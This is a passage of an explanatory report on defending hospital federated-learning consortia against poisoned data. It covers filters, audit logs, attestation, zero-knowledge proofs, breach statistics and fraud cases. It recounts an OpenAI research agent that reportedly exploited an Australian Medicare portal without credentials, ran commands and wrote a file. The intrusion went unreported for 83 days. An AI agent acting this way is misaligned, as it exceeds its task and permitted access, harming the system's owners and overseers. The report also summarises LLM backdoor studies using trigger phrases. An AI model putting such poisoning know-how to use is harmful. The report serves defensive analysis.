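Precautions against a compromised partner also catch honest faults, which are probably much more common than sabotage. The practitioners in *SoK* chose inaccuracy caused by poor data more often than any other worry about health-care AI. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *ASMR*, tested whether one filter could handle both problems. They simulated ten sites training a model to classify images of bowel-cancer tissue. Some of the faulty sites sent deliberately corrupted updates, while others followed the procedure but trained on images with simulated defects, such as grease spots or stray blood cells on the slide. The filter compared the directions of the sites' updates and excluded those that differed most from the rest. It caught both kinds of fault without being given the number of faulty sites.

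This is encouraging, but each site got a random share of the same image collection, which made the test easier because the honest sites resembled one another far more than real hospitals do. The filter also ranks the sites by how unusual their updates are and excludes those beyond the largest gap. Because there is always a largest gap, the rule as Konstantin and colleagues describe it would exclude at least one site even if all ten were honest.

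Each hospital could take the simpler precaution of testing the returned model on its own patients, separately by age and sex, before using it. That could reveal missed pneumonia whether a radiographer falsified the labels, a tired annotator mixed them up or an administrator at the centre edited the model. It would not require excluding or accusing anyone. But four rare cancers a year are too few for a useful test, and the test would miss a backdoor that needs a mark on the image. It also would not show who caused the fault, which the hospital needs to know because it would retrain a careless annotator but dismiss a saboteur.

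## The case for access controls and technical proof

A hospital that finds a fault in the shared model still has to work out who caused it, and it cannot do that from a partner's reputation or general suspicion. Some security specialists prefer to check what people and computers do, whoever they are. Wynn, Mollajafari and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain-Based AI Intelligent Systems in Healthcare*, describe this approach, called zero trust, as trusting nobody by default and verifying every request for access, even from someone already on the network.

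A consortium that works this way doesn't have to judge how likely its partners are to cheat, because it checks every label change in the same way, whether the person behind it is honest, bribed, tired or using a stolen password. Applying the same checks to every hospital also avoids insulting anyone. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* similarly argues that agreements between organisations cannot guarantee security while the software is running, though NVIDIA sells some of the hardware its solution needs.

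Most of these checks concern what happens to a record after it enters the system, but a person with legitimate access can enter a false one.

### One X-ray from the scanner to the training set

A radiographer at hospital D X-rays a patient with pneumonia and sends the image to the archive. If everyone on the shift shares a login, nobody can later tell who did what, so each person needs an individual account with only the rights the job requires. The radiographer can add images but cannot relabel them. A researcher can read the training copy but has no access to the clinical archive. An AI agent gets its own account instead of using a doctor's. These limits stop a radiographer from relabelling a few hundred X-rays, but not from adding a crafted image.

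Next, an annotator labels the X-ray "pneumonia". If somebody later tries to change the label to "normal", two-person approval blocks the change until a second qualified person accepts it from their own account. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset that nobody can download until its designated owners have signed, and a hospital could apply the same rule to label changes. This stops a lone annotator or a thief with one stolen account. It fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves everything without looking, which is a real danger when nearly all changes are genuine corrections. It also does not cover the original label, so an annotator can enter "normal" at the start without anyone's approval unless the hospital pays two people to read every image.

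The hospital records each of these actions in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. One way to build it is to store in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. If an administrator edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so they would have to rewrite every later entry as well. Someone with full control of the machine could do that, so the hospital should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside, such as the coordinating centre. A system administrator then cannot hide the change, because the rewritten log would not match the hash held outside.

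A consortium's software may not already do this. NVIDIA's *Auditing* describes FLARE's log as a text file in the hospital's own workspace. Anyone who can write to that workspace could presumably edit the file, and at a small hospital that person may be the engineer whose actions the log records.

That engineer then copies the X-ray and its label into the training set. To catch changes made during the copying, somebody else picks some of the training records and compares their images and reports with the originals in the archive. This check also finds honest export mistakes. But if an insider has already falsified the archive, the two copies will agree, so a careful checker would also look at other parts of the patient's record. For example, if a patient labelled "normal" spent the following week on antibiotics for pneumonia, the label should be checked again.

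Finally, the hospital freezes this version of the dataset and registers its hash with the coordinating centre. If the training computer recomputes the hash before every round, nobody can swap records between rounds or alter the evidence after an investigation begins without being detected. The hospital can still correct errors, but each correction produces a new version with a new hash, and the hospital keeps the old version.

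If the hospital also registers a hash for each label, so that an investigator can see which one changed, it should mix a secret random number into each label before hashing it. Otherwise anybody could hash "pneumonia" and "normal" and see which result matched. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The hospital cannot change the value afterwards, and nobody else can read it until the hospital reveals it.

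### Relabelling a random sample

None of the steps so far tests whether the annotator labeled the records correctly. To test that, a clinician who cannot see the existing labels has to relabel some of the records. These should be chosen at random, because an insider who knew which records the clinician would check could tamper only with the others.

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 records, 250 of them with false labels, and the clinician relabels a sample of 300. The sample covers 1.5% of the records, so each false label has a 98.5% chance of being left out. The chance that all 250 are left out is about 0.985²⁵⁰, or 2%, so the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one false label.

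Now suppose the clinician instead draws the 300 records from a pool of one million, the combined total of 50 hospitals this size. The sample covers 0.03% of the pool. The chance that it contains none of the 250 is about 0.9997²⁵⁰, or 93%, so it contains at least one about 7% of the time.

| Records | False labels | Records checked | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 250 | 300 | 98% |
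| 20,000 | 20 | 300 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 300 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 15,000 | 98% |

A consortium should therefore check 300 records at each hospital, not 300 overall. For 50 hospitals, that makes 15,000 records. At two minutes per X-ray, the work would take 10 hours at each hospital and 500 hours in total. The 250 false labels in a million are close to what Abtahi and colleagues consider sufficient for their attack on a pneumonia detector, so a small audit of the whole pool would probably miss the attack.

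Even if the sample includes false labels, the clinician may not recognise them as sabotage. If 5% of the labels at the hospital are honest mistakes, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 wrong labels without a saboteur and about 19 with one. Chance alone often moves the count by four, so the clinician would reasonably put the false labels down to carelessness. The log could help. If it showed that several of the wrong labels came from one account that rarely labels X-rays, the hospital would have reason to investigate.

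The calculation also assumes that the clinician can recognise a false record by looking at it. This assumption fails for clean-label poisoning, where the label is correct and the tampering is in the image, so even relabelling all 20,000 records would not help. A hospital could have its scanners hash each image at capture to expose later changes to the pixels, but this would not cover the images in its archive that patients bring from elsewhere.

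### Certificates and approval of code

Once training starts, the partners need to know whose computers are connecting. According to NVIDIA's *Identity Security*, the administrator of a FLARE project issues a digital certificate to the central server and to each hospital and user, inside a password-protected startup kit. A hospital's computer and the server connect only if both hold valid certificates. This keeps out strangers posing as hospital D, but not D's own engineer, who has a genuine kit. NVIDIA acknowledges that people have to hand out the kits, so the system's security depends on those people.

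Each hospital can also decide what code runs on its machines. Before version 2.2.1 of FLARE, the central server enforced one policy for everybody. Now each hospital's administrator writes a local policy file setting out what each kind of user may do there, and the hospital's own software enforces it. In NVIDIA's sample file, a lead researcher from any organisation may submit a training job, but may include custom code only at their own organisation's sites.

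Suppose a researcher at hospital A submits a job with custom code for all five hospitals. The server confirms that the researcher may submit jobs and accepts the job. When the job is due to run, each hospital checks it again under its own policy, and hospital D's computer rejects it. These local checks address much of Bottomly and colleagues' worry about a lead researcher who wants to run new code at every site.

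The protection depends on the details of the file, though. The same sample policy lets the project's administrator do anything at the hospital. FLARE can also restrict jobs to a list of approved software components, but according to NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection*, it skips this check for jobs with authorised custom code. A hospital that adds its own authorisation check should test it carefully, because FLARE treats the job as approved if the check returns no result.

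Other platforms offer similar controls. Kassem and colleagues, who include staff from NVIDIA and several of its competitors, report that Flower can require a trusted party to vet and sign an application before it runs. Fed-BioMed requires each hospital to approve a training workflow first. Apheris lets the data holder specify which named users may run which computations on which datasets. Kassem and colleagues complain that organisations write these rules in incompatible ways, and propose shared templates that computers can read and enforce.

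These policies protect hospital D from its partners much more than they protect the partners from D, because D's administrator writes D's policy. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* notes that this administrator can also install custom code locally. To find out what D's computer ran, the partners need evidence that D's staff cannot forge.

### Attestation of the training computer

Attestation gets that evidence from the hardware. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains how it works with a protected area of a processor that neither other programs nor the operating system can read. The processor produces a report containing a hash of the code running in that area, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The coordinating centre checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the code the partners approved. If D's engineer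 has added a line that multiplies the update by −15, the two hashes will differ.

The report can also carry other data, so the approved code could hash the training set and include the result. This would prevent an engineer from reporting the registered hash while training on different records, which dataset registration alone cannot do.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built a more detailed version called Sentinel. It records the path the training program takes from step to step and monitors important variables, including the loaded data, the gradients and the model's parameters. At the start of each round, the server sends a new number that the signed report must contain, so nobody can reuse an honest report from an earlier round.

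The researchers tested Sentinel with 100 simulated participants over 30 rounds, on small pictures of clothing and everyday objects. Some attacks diverted the program to a malicious training routine, and others replaced honest updates with crafted ones. On the everyday objects, with data spread unevenly across participants, the backdoor attacks succeeded on 39% and 68% of the triggered images under plain averaging, and on none with Sentinel. On Raspberry Pi computers, which are about the size of a bank card, the monitoring added roughly 9% to 20% to training time and under 1% to memory use. The server checked each report in less than seven thousandths of a second.

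The overhead looks acceptable, but these tiny machines are a poor guide to a hospital server with a powerful graphics processor. The perfect score was against attacks the researchers designed to tamper with the program while it ran, which is exactly what Sentinel watches. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only once the program has loaded it, so a label that somebody falsified the week before would load normally and produce a valid report.

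Hospitals cannot yet treat attestation as an ordinary product feature either. FLARE's version is a technical preview, and NVIDIA presents it mainly as a way to stop partners from stealing a valuable model. It also disables logins to the protected machine, which keeps out the local engineer. But NVIDIA warns that an attacker who modifies the code before the protected machine starts can escape detection unless the designers have extended the checks from the hardware to the application. Bugs in the approved code are also a danger, because the buggy code would still pass attestation.

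### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Hospital D could use one to show that it produced its update by running the agreed training procedure on the dataset it registered, without showing anyone an X-ray. D first publishes a commitment to the dataset. It then trains the model and produces a proof that links the commitment to the update. If D's engineer changed the update or swapped the data, they could not produce a valid proof. Unlike with attestation, the partners do not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

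Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, have built such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and works well on tables of data, such as laboratory results. Repeating the whole training process inside a proof would take too much computation, so they check the finished trees. The proof follows each record through each tree to its endpoint, rebuilds the totals behind each branching point, and confirms that every branch was the best one available. They tested it on a breast cancer dataset and two non-medical ones. The proof requires a modified form of XGBoost, which stayed within 1% of the usual accuracy.

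They also found security holes in some earlier proof systems, so a mathematical proof of training can be trusted only if the program that checks it is sound. These proof systems do arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock, and a cheat could exploit the wrap-around to pass off a model from somewhere else.

ZKBoost is for one owner training alone, and its trees are far simpler than the neural networks that read X-rays. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than a model's individual answers, because training is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex. Reported proving times vary widely. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) mentions one system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second computation on handwritten digits, and another that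 needed less than a second per training step for a network with ten million parameters. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image network called VGG-11. If hospital D made 200 such steps in a round, proving that round would take 50 hours, and the German lung project ran for a thousand rounds.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving only how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The auditor chooses the test questions after the trainer has committed to the model, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. Hospitals have less use for such proofs, since they all receive the shared model and can test it themselves. The method might help where secure aggregation hides each hospital's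 own model from the centre. Like other performance tests, it would usually miss a backdoor.

An auditor can also query a registered dataset without the data leaving the hospital. The survey describes ZkAudit, in which the auditor requests any calculation on the committed data and receives the result with a proof that it is correct. For example, the centre could ask what share of D's patients under 40 have a pneumonia label. The result would be correct for the registered labels, even if some of those labels were false.

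### Proofs about the coordinating centre

The centre's calculation is much simpler than training, so it is easier to prove correct. In *zkFL-Health*, Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik (2025) simulated five hospitals jointly training a chest X-ray model with about eight million parameters. Each hospital committed to its update, and the centre had to prove that it had combined exactly those updates by the agreed rule. An administrator who dropped hospital E's update could not produce a valid proof.

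Generating each round's proof took 45 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, or about 10 minutes on an ordinary computer without one. For a thousand rounds, that would take about 13 hours with the graphics processor or a week without it. Checking a proof took less than a hundredth of a second. The model was almost as accurate as one trained with ordinary federated training, scoring 0.864 out of 1 compared with 0.865.

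These results do not show whether the system resists poisoning by a hospital. Sharma and colleagues claim that it rejects poisoned updates because every update needs a proof of valid local training. But the proof they timed covers only how the updates are combined, and it relies on protected hardware for the full eight-million-parameter calculation. Elsewhere they concede that such proofs show that a computation is correct, not that the data are true. They report no tests under attack.

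Some consortia will also want the centre to exclude suspicious updates before combining the rest. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the centre to prove that it applied the agreed filter correctly. This is harder because the proof has to cover every comparison. In tests under several poisoning attacks, average accuracy fell by less than 4%, and the proofs took minutes to generate and verify.

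Their design has two drawbacks for hospitals. The centre sees every hospital's update in the clear, so a consortium cannot combine the design with secure aggregation as it stands. The published proof also hides which hospitals the filter excluded, and how many, to avoid giving attackers hints. Hospital E, with its unusual young patients, could therefore verify that the centre had followed the rules and still not learn that the filter had excluded it.

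### Shared ledgers

A consortium also has to keep its commitments, proofs and approvals somewhere. If the centre keeps them, an administrator there could alter them. In a shared ledger, several partners keep copies of the same append-only log and must agree on each new entry, so none of them can rewrite it alone. A sensible design puts only hashes and proofs in the ledger and keeps patient data and models out of it.

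For a consortium with few members, speed is unlikely to be a problem. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a private ledger run by the partners would confirm an entry in under half a second at negligible cost per round, while the public Ethereum network would take about 12 seconds and cost $8.50. Their test does not establish the private ledger's security, however, because its three organisations reached agreement using Raft, a method that tolerates computers that crash but not ones that send false information.

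Wynn and colleagues simulated a ledger-based system on a dataset of 570 breast tumour samples and attacked it with poisoned data, malicious updates and fake participants. In one configuration, the malicious updates cut the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, to 0.78, and a filter based on each participant's history brought it back to 0.91. Most ledger operations took between 19 and 39 milliseconds, but everything ran on one local machine, so hospitals on separate networks should expect longer delays. The system kept out the fake participants because they had no valid identities, but this offers less reassurance about insider threats, since a hospital's own staff do have valid identities.

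Ledgers can also replace the coordinating centre. In *PoCQ*, a design by Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), small committees of hospitals judge each other's updates and publish their votes and the numbers behind them. Any hospital can redo the calculation and expose a partner that voted dishonestly against a rival. The committees still rely on statistical filtering to spot a bad update. In tests on images of bowel tissue with five poisoning attacks, the checking took half as long as in the fastest existing system and 92% less time than in one where hospitals retrain each other's models.

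Abed and colleagues set different penalties for proven and suspected misconduct. A hospital is permanently removed only if the ledger proves misconduct, such as copying another hospital's update. If its updates merely look odd, it is suspended temporarily. They make this distinction because an honest hospital takes its data with it when it leaves.

### What the controls can prove

Suppose the radiographer at hospital D also has permission to label X-rays, and enters "normal" for a patient with pneumonia. The account is genuine and the log records the action correctly. The hospital registers the dataset with the false label, approved code trains on that dataset, and the proof of training is valid. Every partner's copy of the ledger shows the same hash. None of these controls proves that the label was correct when the radiographer entered it.

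| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Individual account | Which account acted | Whether its owner was using it |
| Site certificate | Which hospital's credentials the computer used | Whether an insider was controlling it |
| Two-person approval | Two accounts accepted a change | Whether both people looked |
| Append-only log | Nobody has altered the recorded actions | Actions outside the logged system |
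| Dataset hash | The data have not changed since registration | Whether they were true at registration |
| Attestation | Which code ran | Whether the code was sound and its data true |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The result follows from the registered data | Whether those data were true |
| Proof of aggregation | The centre combined the committed updates by the agreed rule | Whether the updates were honest |
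| Shared ledger | The partners hold the same entries | Whether the entries were true |

Checking the data against the source record and relabelling it independently come closest to testing whether it is accurate, but both provide only a second opinion, usually about a sample.

The other controls are still worth having because they narrow the search when something goes wrong. If hospital D discovers the false labels a year later, it can find the account that entered them, list everything else that account changed, and tell the partners which rounds used the affected dataset. Without a log or frozen versions, D might be unable to show that the labels were false at the time of training. The controls also force an insider to act early and under a named account, which would probably deter some people.

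### The burden on small hospitals

Smaller hospitals have to do more checking relative to their size. Suppose 1.25% of the labels at each hospital are false, as in the sampling example. For a 98% chance of including at least one false label, hospital A would have to relabel about 300 of its 4,000 records. Hospital E would have to relabel about 240 of its 500, nearly half, and it may have only one or two people qualified to do it. Two-person approval is also difficult with so few specialists. A department with one children's radiologist would have to ask another hospital for the second opinion, which means sharing an image that federated learning was supposed to keep inside the hospital.

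Hardware is another obstacle. FLARE's attestation for hospitals' own servers currently requires particular AMD processors paired with NVIDIA's H100 or Blackwell graphics processors. This excludes the much cheaper T4 cards that Sharma and colleagues chose to represent ordinary hospital equipment. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense at the coordinating centre, where one expensive machine can serve all participants. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), each participant instead proves, on its own machine, how a model performs on a small batch of its own test data. Checking a proof adds only milliseconds, but creating one for a modern neural network can be a substantial burden, even with a batch of only ten examples.

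These controls also take up staff time. Wynn and colleagues warn that excessive security checks can interrupt daily work and cause discontent, and that old, poorly connected hospital systems make zero trust hard to apply. Boutros lists operational complexity among the drawbacks of federated learning even without these controls. A hospital's right to approve code is also of little use if nobody there can read it. The shared policy templates that Kassem and colleagues propose could help, as could a larger partner that reviews code for the smaller ones.

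A hospital can limit the disruption by applying the strictest rules only to the training copy of its data. A doctor correcting a diagnosis at night should not have to wait for a second signature. However, this leaves the clinical archive open to the people who use it every day, which makes comparing the training copy with the source record less reliable.

Whoever pays, a small consortium should probably start with individual accounts, logs whose hashes are stored off site, frozen datasets and a relabelled sample of each hospital's data. These measures need little new computing equipment, and relabelling also catches honest mistakes. Proofs of local training can wait until they cost less, since they would not stop or expose people who falsify records.

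## How often hospital records are altered by insiders or intruders

How much a consortium should spend on these controls depends partly on how often people tamper with hospital records. The argument from contract assumes that attackers rarely compromise a hospital. This seems wrong because attacks on hospitals are common, but most of them could not damage a shared model. The model learns something false only if somebody changes the records. An intruder who only reads or copies records does not change them. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, may delay a training round or keep a hospital's data out of it.

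### What the breach figures count

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely used annual count by the American telecoms company Verizon, includes 1,492 security incidents in health care from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Of the 1,492 incidents, 1,438 were breaches. If an employee relabelled a thousand X-rays but copied nothing, that would not count as a breach. The case could appear only among the other 54 incidents, as could attacks that only locked files. Some of the 1,438 breaches may also have involved altered records, but the health-care figures do not separate them.

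Official US figures also do not show how often records are altered. According to Paubox's *OCR reports 242 million records exposed in 2024*, the government counted 663 large breaches that year, each affecting at least 500 people. One ransomware attack, on the claims processor Change Healthcare, affected about 192 million of the 242.9 million people involved. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* (2026) gives a count 4.3% lower for 2025, though late reports were still arriving. The US health department's Office for Civil Rights, which keeps the list of breaches, files recent cases under headings such as "Hacking/IT Incident" and "Unauthorized Access/Disclosure". Neither heading shows whether anyone changed a record. The list also mixes hospitals with eye clinics and software contractors, so it does not give a rate for hospitals.

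Verizon attributes 19% of the health-care breaches to internal actors, a category that covers mistakes, such as posting a letter to the wrong patient, as well as sabotage. The HIPAA Journal's *Verizon*, a trade summary of the same figures, attributes about 40% of the human-related incidents to misdelivery, 25% to loss and 20% to badly configured systems. The blogger Dissent (2018), in *Verizon 2018 Protected Health Information Data Breach Report*, quoted an older Verizon finding that insiders were involved in 58% of 1,368 health-care incidents. The two figures come from different datasets, and the insider share also falls when outsiders attack more, so the lower share today does not show that staff have become more careful or more honest.

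Verizon found a financial motive in 99% of the health-care breaches. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that criminals have easier ways to make money than poisoning a model. But ransomware weakens another of their arguments, that intruders get in briefly and steal data without changing anything. A gang that can encrypt a hospital's files can usually overwrite them too. It has little reason to alter them quietly, since a hospital that notices nothing will not pay. The lack of profit in tampering may therefore protect hospitals more than any difficulty in getting access.

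The risk also grows with the number of hospitals in a federation. Suppose each hospital has a 2% chance per year of an intrusion that would let somebody change clinical records. Over five years, the chance of at least one such intrusion is about 40% for five hospitals and 87% for 20. If only one in a hundred of these intruders changes anything, the chance that records are altered at any of the 20 hospitals is about 2%. Both the annual intrusion rate and the share of intruders who alter records are invented. The breach figures could help improve the first estimate, but they provide almost no evidence about the second.

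### Staff who falsified records

Better evidence about alteration comes from individual cases. At Perry Hospital in Georgia, a mammography technician who had fallen behind with her work logged in as the hospital's radiologists and filed normal results for nearly 1,300 women whose scans no doctor had read. The hospital found out in 2010, after one of the women had another mammogram elsewhere that showed cancer.

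The technician had much the same access as the radiographer in the hypothetical insider scenarios, but she seems to have wanted only to clear a backlog. Prosecutors brought charges over ten patients with cancer. Most women who have a mammogram do not have cancer, so most of her invented results were probably correct by chance. If those ten were the only errors, a hospital that checked every report would have found fewer than 1% of them wrong, a rate that would look like ordinary human error. The access log would have attributed her reports to the radiologists.

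The closest precedent for an insider corrupting the data used to train a shared model is probably a fraud in breast cancer trials run by a North American network of hospitals, which sent their patients' data to a coordinating centre in Pittsburgh. Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St Luc Hospital in Montreal, falsified details so that ineligible women could take part. In 1990, staff at the centre noticed two versions of one patient's surgical report with different dates. The US Office of Research Integrity documented 115 fabrications or falsifications, affecting 99 patients and going back to 1977.

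St Luc had supplied about 16% of the women in the network's best-known trial, which compared removing the tumour with removing the whole breast. Statisticians repeated the analysis without that hospital and reached the same conclusion. This is reassuring about the effect of one bad site, although Poisson was not trying to change the result. Detection is a greater concern, because the fraud lasted 13 years even though the centre received forms for individual patients, and a centre that received only model updates would never have seen the two dates.

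In the third case, a technician, Walter DeNino, caught his superior, Eric Poehlman, falsifying data. Poehlman studied ageing and metabolism at the University of Vermont. After Poehlman took a spreadsheet home, DeNino noticed that figures that had contradicted Poehlman's hypothesis now supported it. DeNino checked them against the original records and reported him. In 2006 a court sentenced Poehlman to a year and a day in prison.

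All three frauds came to light because somebody compared the false record with one the falsifier had not altered. None of the three people was trying to damage an AI model, and only Poehlman's fraud, which helped him win research grants, had an obvious connection to money. A consortium that looks only for saboteurs and thieves would overlook people like them. These cases don't show how common falsification is, because nobody can count the people who were never caught.

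### Scans altered in an experiment

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that could add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them while matching the surrounding tissue. They gave 80 scans to three radiologists with two to seven years' experience, without saying that 60 were altered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in about 99% of the cases with an added tumour and cleared about 95% of the patients whose tumours the software had removed. An AI screening model found cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours were removed from the scans.

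The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for tampering in 20 more scans. The added tumours still fooled them 60% or 70% of the time, and the removals 87% or 90%. The paper gives different figures in its introduction and results section. All of these figures are imprecise because the second test included only five scans of each kind.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could reach the scans in a real hospital. With the hospital's permission, they got into its radiology department at night and used a scan of a medical dummy to show that they could intercept and alter scans sent from the CT scanner to the archive. The hospital had not effectively encrypted this traffic. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting such traffic was not common practice.

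These results are more alarming for the patient than for a shared model. If a radiologist labels a scan "cancer" because of a convincing fake tumour, the model still learns that such a shape means cancer. The training example becomes misleading when the label comes from a source other than the altered scan. For example, if the software removes a tumour from the scan and the hospital takes the label from a biopsy, the model learns that a healthy-looking lung has cancer. A clinician who relabelled that scan would disagree with the biopsy and might reasonably conclude that the tumour was hard to see.

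There is little sign that image archives have become much safer. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers visible from the internet. In 2023, the German security company Aplite reported more than 3,800, although the two searches may not have used the same method. Verizon found that organisations in all industries fully fixed only 26% of their critical software vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The HIPAA Journal expects hospitals to stay exposed for longer because they tend to have older systems.

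The most useful defence Mirsky and colleagues describe is for the scanner to sign each image digitally, so that any later change is obvious. The standard file format for medical images already allowed this in 2019, but the researchers had not seen an archive use it. A consortium could ask each partner whether its scanners sign images and whether it encrypts traffic to its archive.

### Surgisphere's unseen hospitals

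Reviewers can also accept hospital data that no outsider has inspected. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of COVID-19 treatments purportedly covering 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose data had also been used in a study published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* earlier that month. The *Lancet* study linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, and the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug.

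Both papers had passed peer review, but outside researchers soon noticed odd figures. The *Lancet* study included 73 deaths in Australia by a date when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong region. Hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney told *The Guardian* they had no role in the database. When independent reviewers asked for the full data, Surgisphere refused, citing confidentiality and its agreements with clients. The journals retracted both papers on 4 June.

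A hospital federation is safer than Surgisphere in one respect, because its partners are real institutions that have signed an agreement. But they also have a genuine duty of confidentiality, which gives a dishonest partner a respectable reason to refuse an inspection. Reviewers had relied on Surgisphere's description of its records, much as a coordinating centre relies on a hospital's description of its training set. The problem was exposed by a public total that Surgisphere did not control. A centre could make a similar check by comparing the number of pneumonia cases each hospital declares with the number in its official returns. This would catch an invented dataset but not a few hundred changed labels.

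### Intrusions in 2026

The HIPAA Journal's figures for February 2026 include a hacking incident that involved Evergreen Healthcare Group's cloud-based medical records and affected 11,795 people. Hospitals draw training data from systems of this kind. The entry has no information on whether the intruder changed anything. The figures also include a breach at a radiology practice in North Carolina, but that intruder got into an employee's email account, which would not normally allow anyone to edit scans.

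In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to the notice OpenAI later sent to Services Australia, the agency in charge, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out the agent's instructions without an account or password (quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It read parts of the program files and settings, then created a small test file and read it back.

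OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or seen patient-level records. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the material as aggregated statistics and denied that the system had been compromised "in any way". That denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's notice, because creating a file on a server changes it. No one has reported that the agent altered any medical statistics.

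Some researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that the website's own archived code directed visitors to an access point that required no login. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by then. The notice, which became public later, describes the agent doing more than following a link, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account of most of what the agent did.

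The portal held no scans or individual records, so this intrusion could not have poisoned a hospital model. The 83-day delay before Services Australia heard of it from OpenAI is more relevant, because an intruder who wanted to alter records would not have reported the intrusion. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and staff did not notice the email until the next day. OpenAI had found the incident only in a retrospective review of its agents' activity. The prime minister's department expects more such incidents, according to its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

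Past breach rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a standards body, believes the models Anthropic released in spring 2026 "fundamentally changed" the threat to health care. The coalition has gathered nearly 100 people from health systems, insurers and industry to write guidance. The claim covers attacks in general, but easier attacks would weaken the argument that poisoning a hospital's data is too much trouble.

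### Why no confirmed poisoning proves little

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a model that hospitals trained together. Abtahi and colleagues would have had good reason to cite one, but all eight of their scenarios are hypothetical. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are not both common and obviously damaging. But few hospital federations have been running for long, so attackers have had few opportunities.

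The lack of publicly confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison a jointly trained model. To confirm a case, somebody would have to notice that the model was wrong, trace the fault to one hospital, show that a person had caused it deliberately and publish the finding. Suppose attackers had poisoned ten such models, and each attack had a 5% chance of being confirmed and published. There would still be a 60% chance that the public had heard of none of them. If each attack had a 50% chance, the figure would fall to about 0.1%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore informative only if hospitals are good at finding and reporting tampering, and most have no routine way to look for it.

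Evidence from one medical journal suggests that false data are easier to detect with access to individual patients' data. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, screened 526 clinical trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He identified false data in 2% of trials when he had only the manuscript, and in 44% when he also had a spreadsheet of individual patients' data. The journal asked for some of the spreadsheets because it already had doubts, so the true difference is probably smaller. But the signs he looked for, such as blocks of duplicated numbers, were often visible only in the patients' data, which a centre coordinating joint training never receives.

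## How much false data from one hospital is enough to corrupt a shared model

Because tampering can go unnoticed, a consortium needs to know how much false data it would take to corrupt a shared model. An insider who has to falsify a tenth of an archive is much more likely to get caught than one who needs only 250 records. The amount needed depends on whether the harm comes from the number of false records or their share of the training data. If the share matters, a large consortium is safer than a small one because it has more accurate records to dilute the false ones. Adding hospitals gives no protection if only the number matters, and it creates more places where someone could insert false records.

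### Backdoors in language models

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

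At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but they worked about equally well in both. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. To check this, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the amount made little difference.

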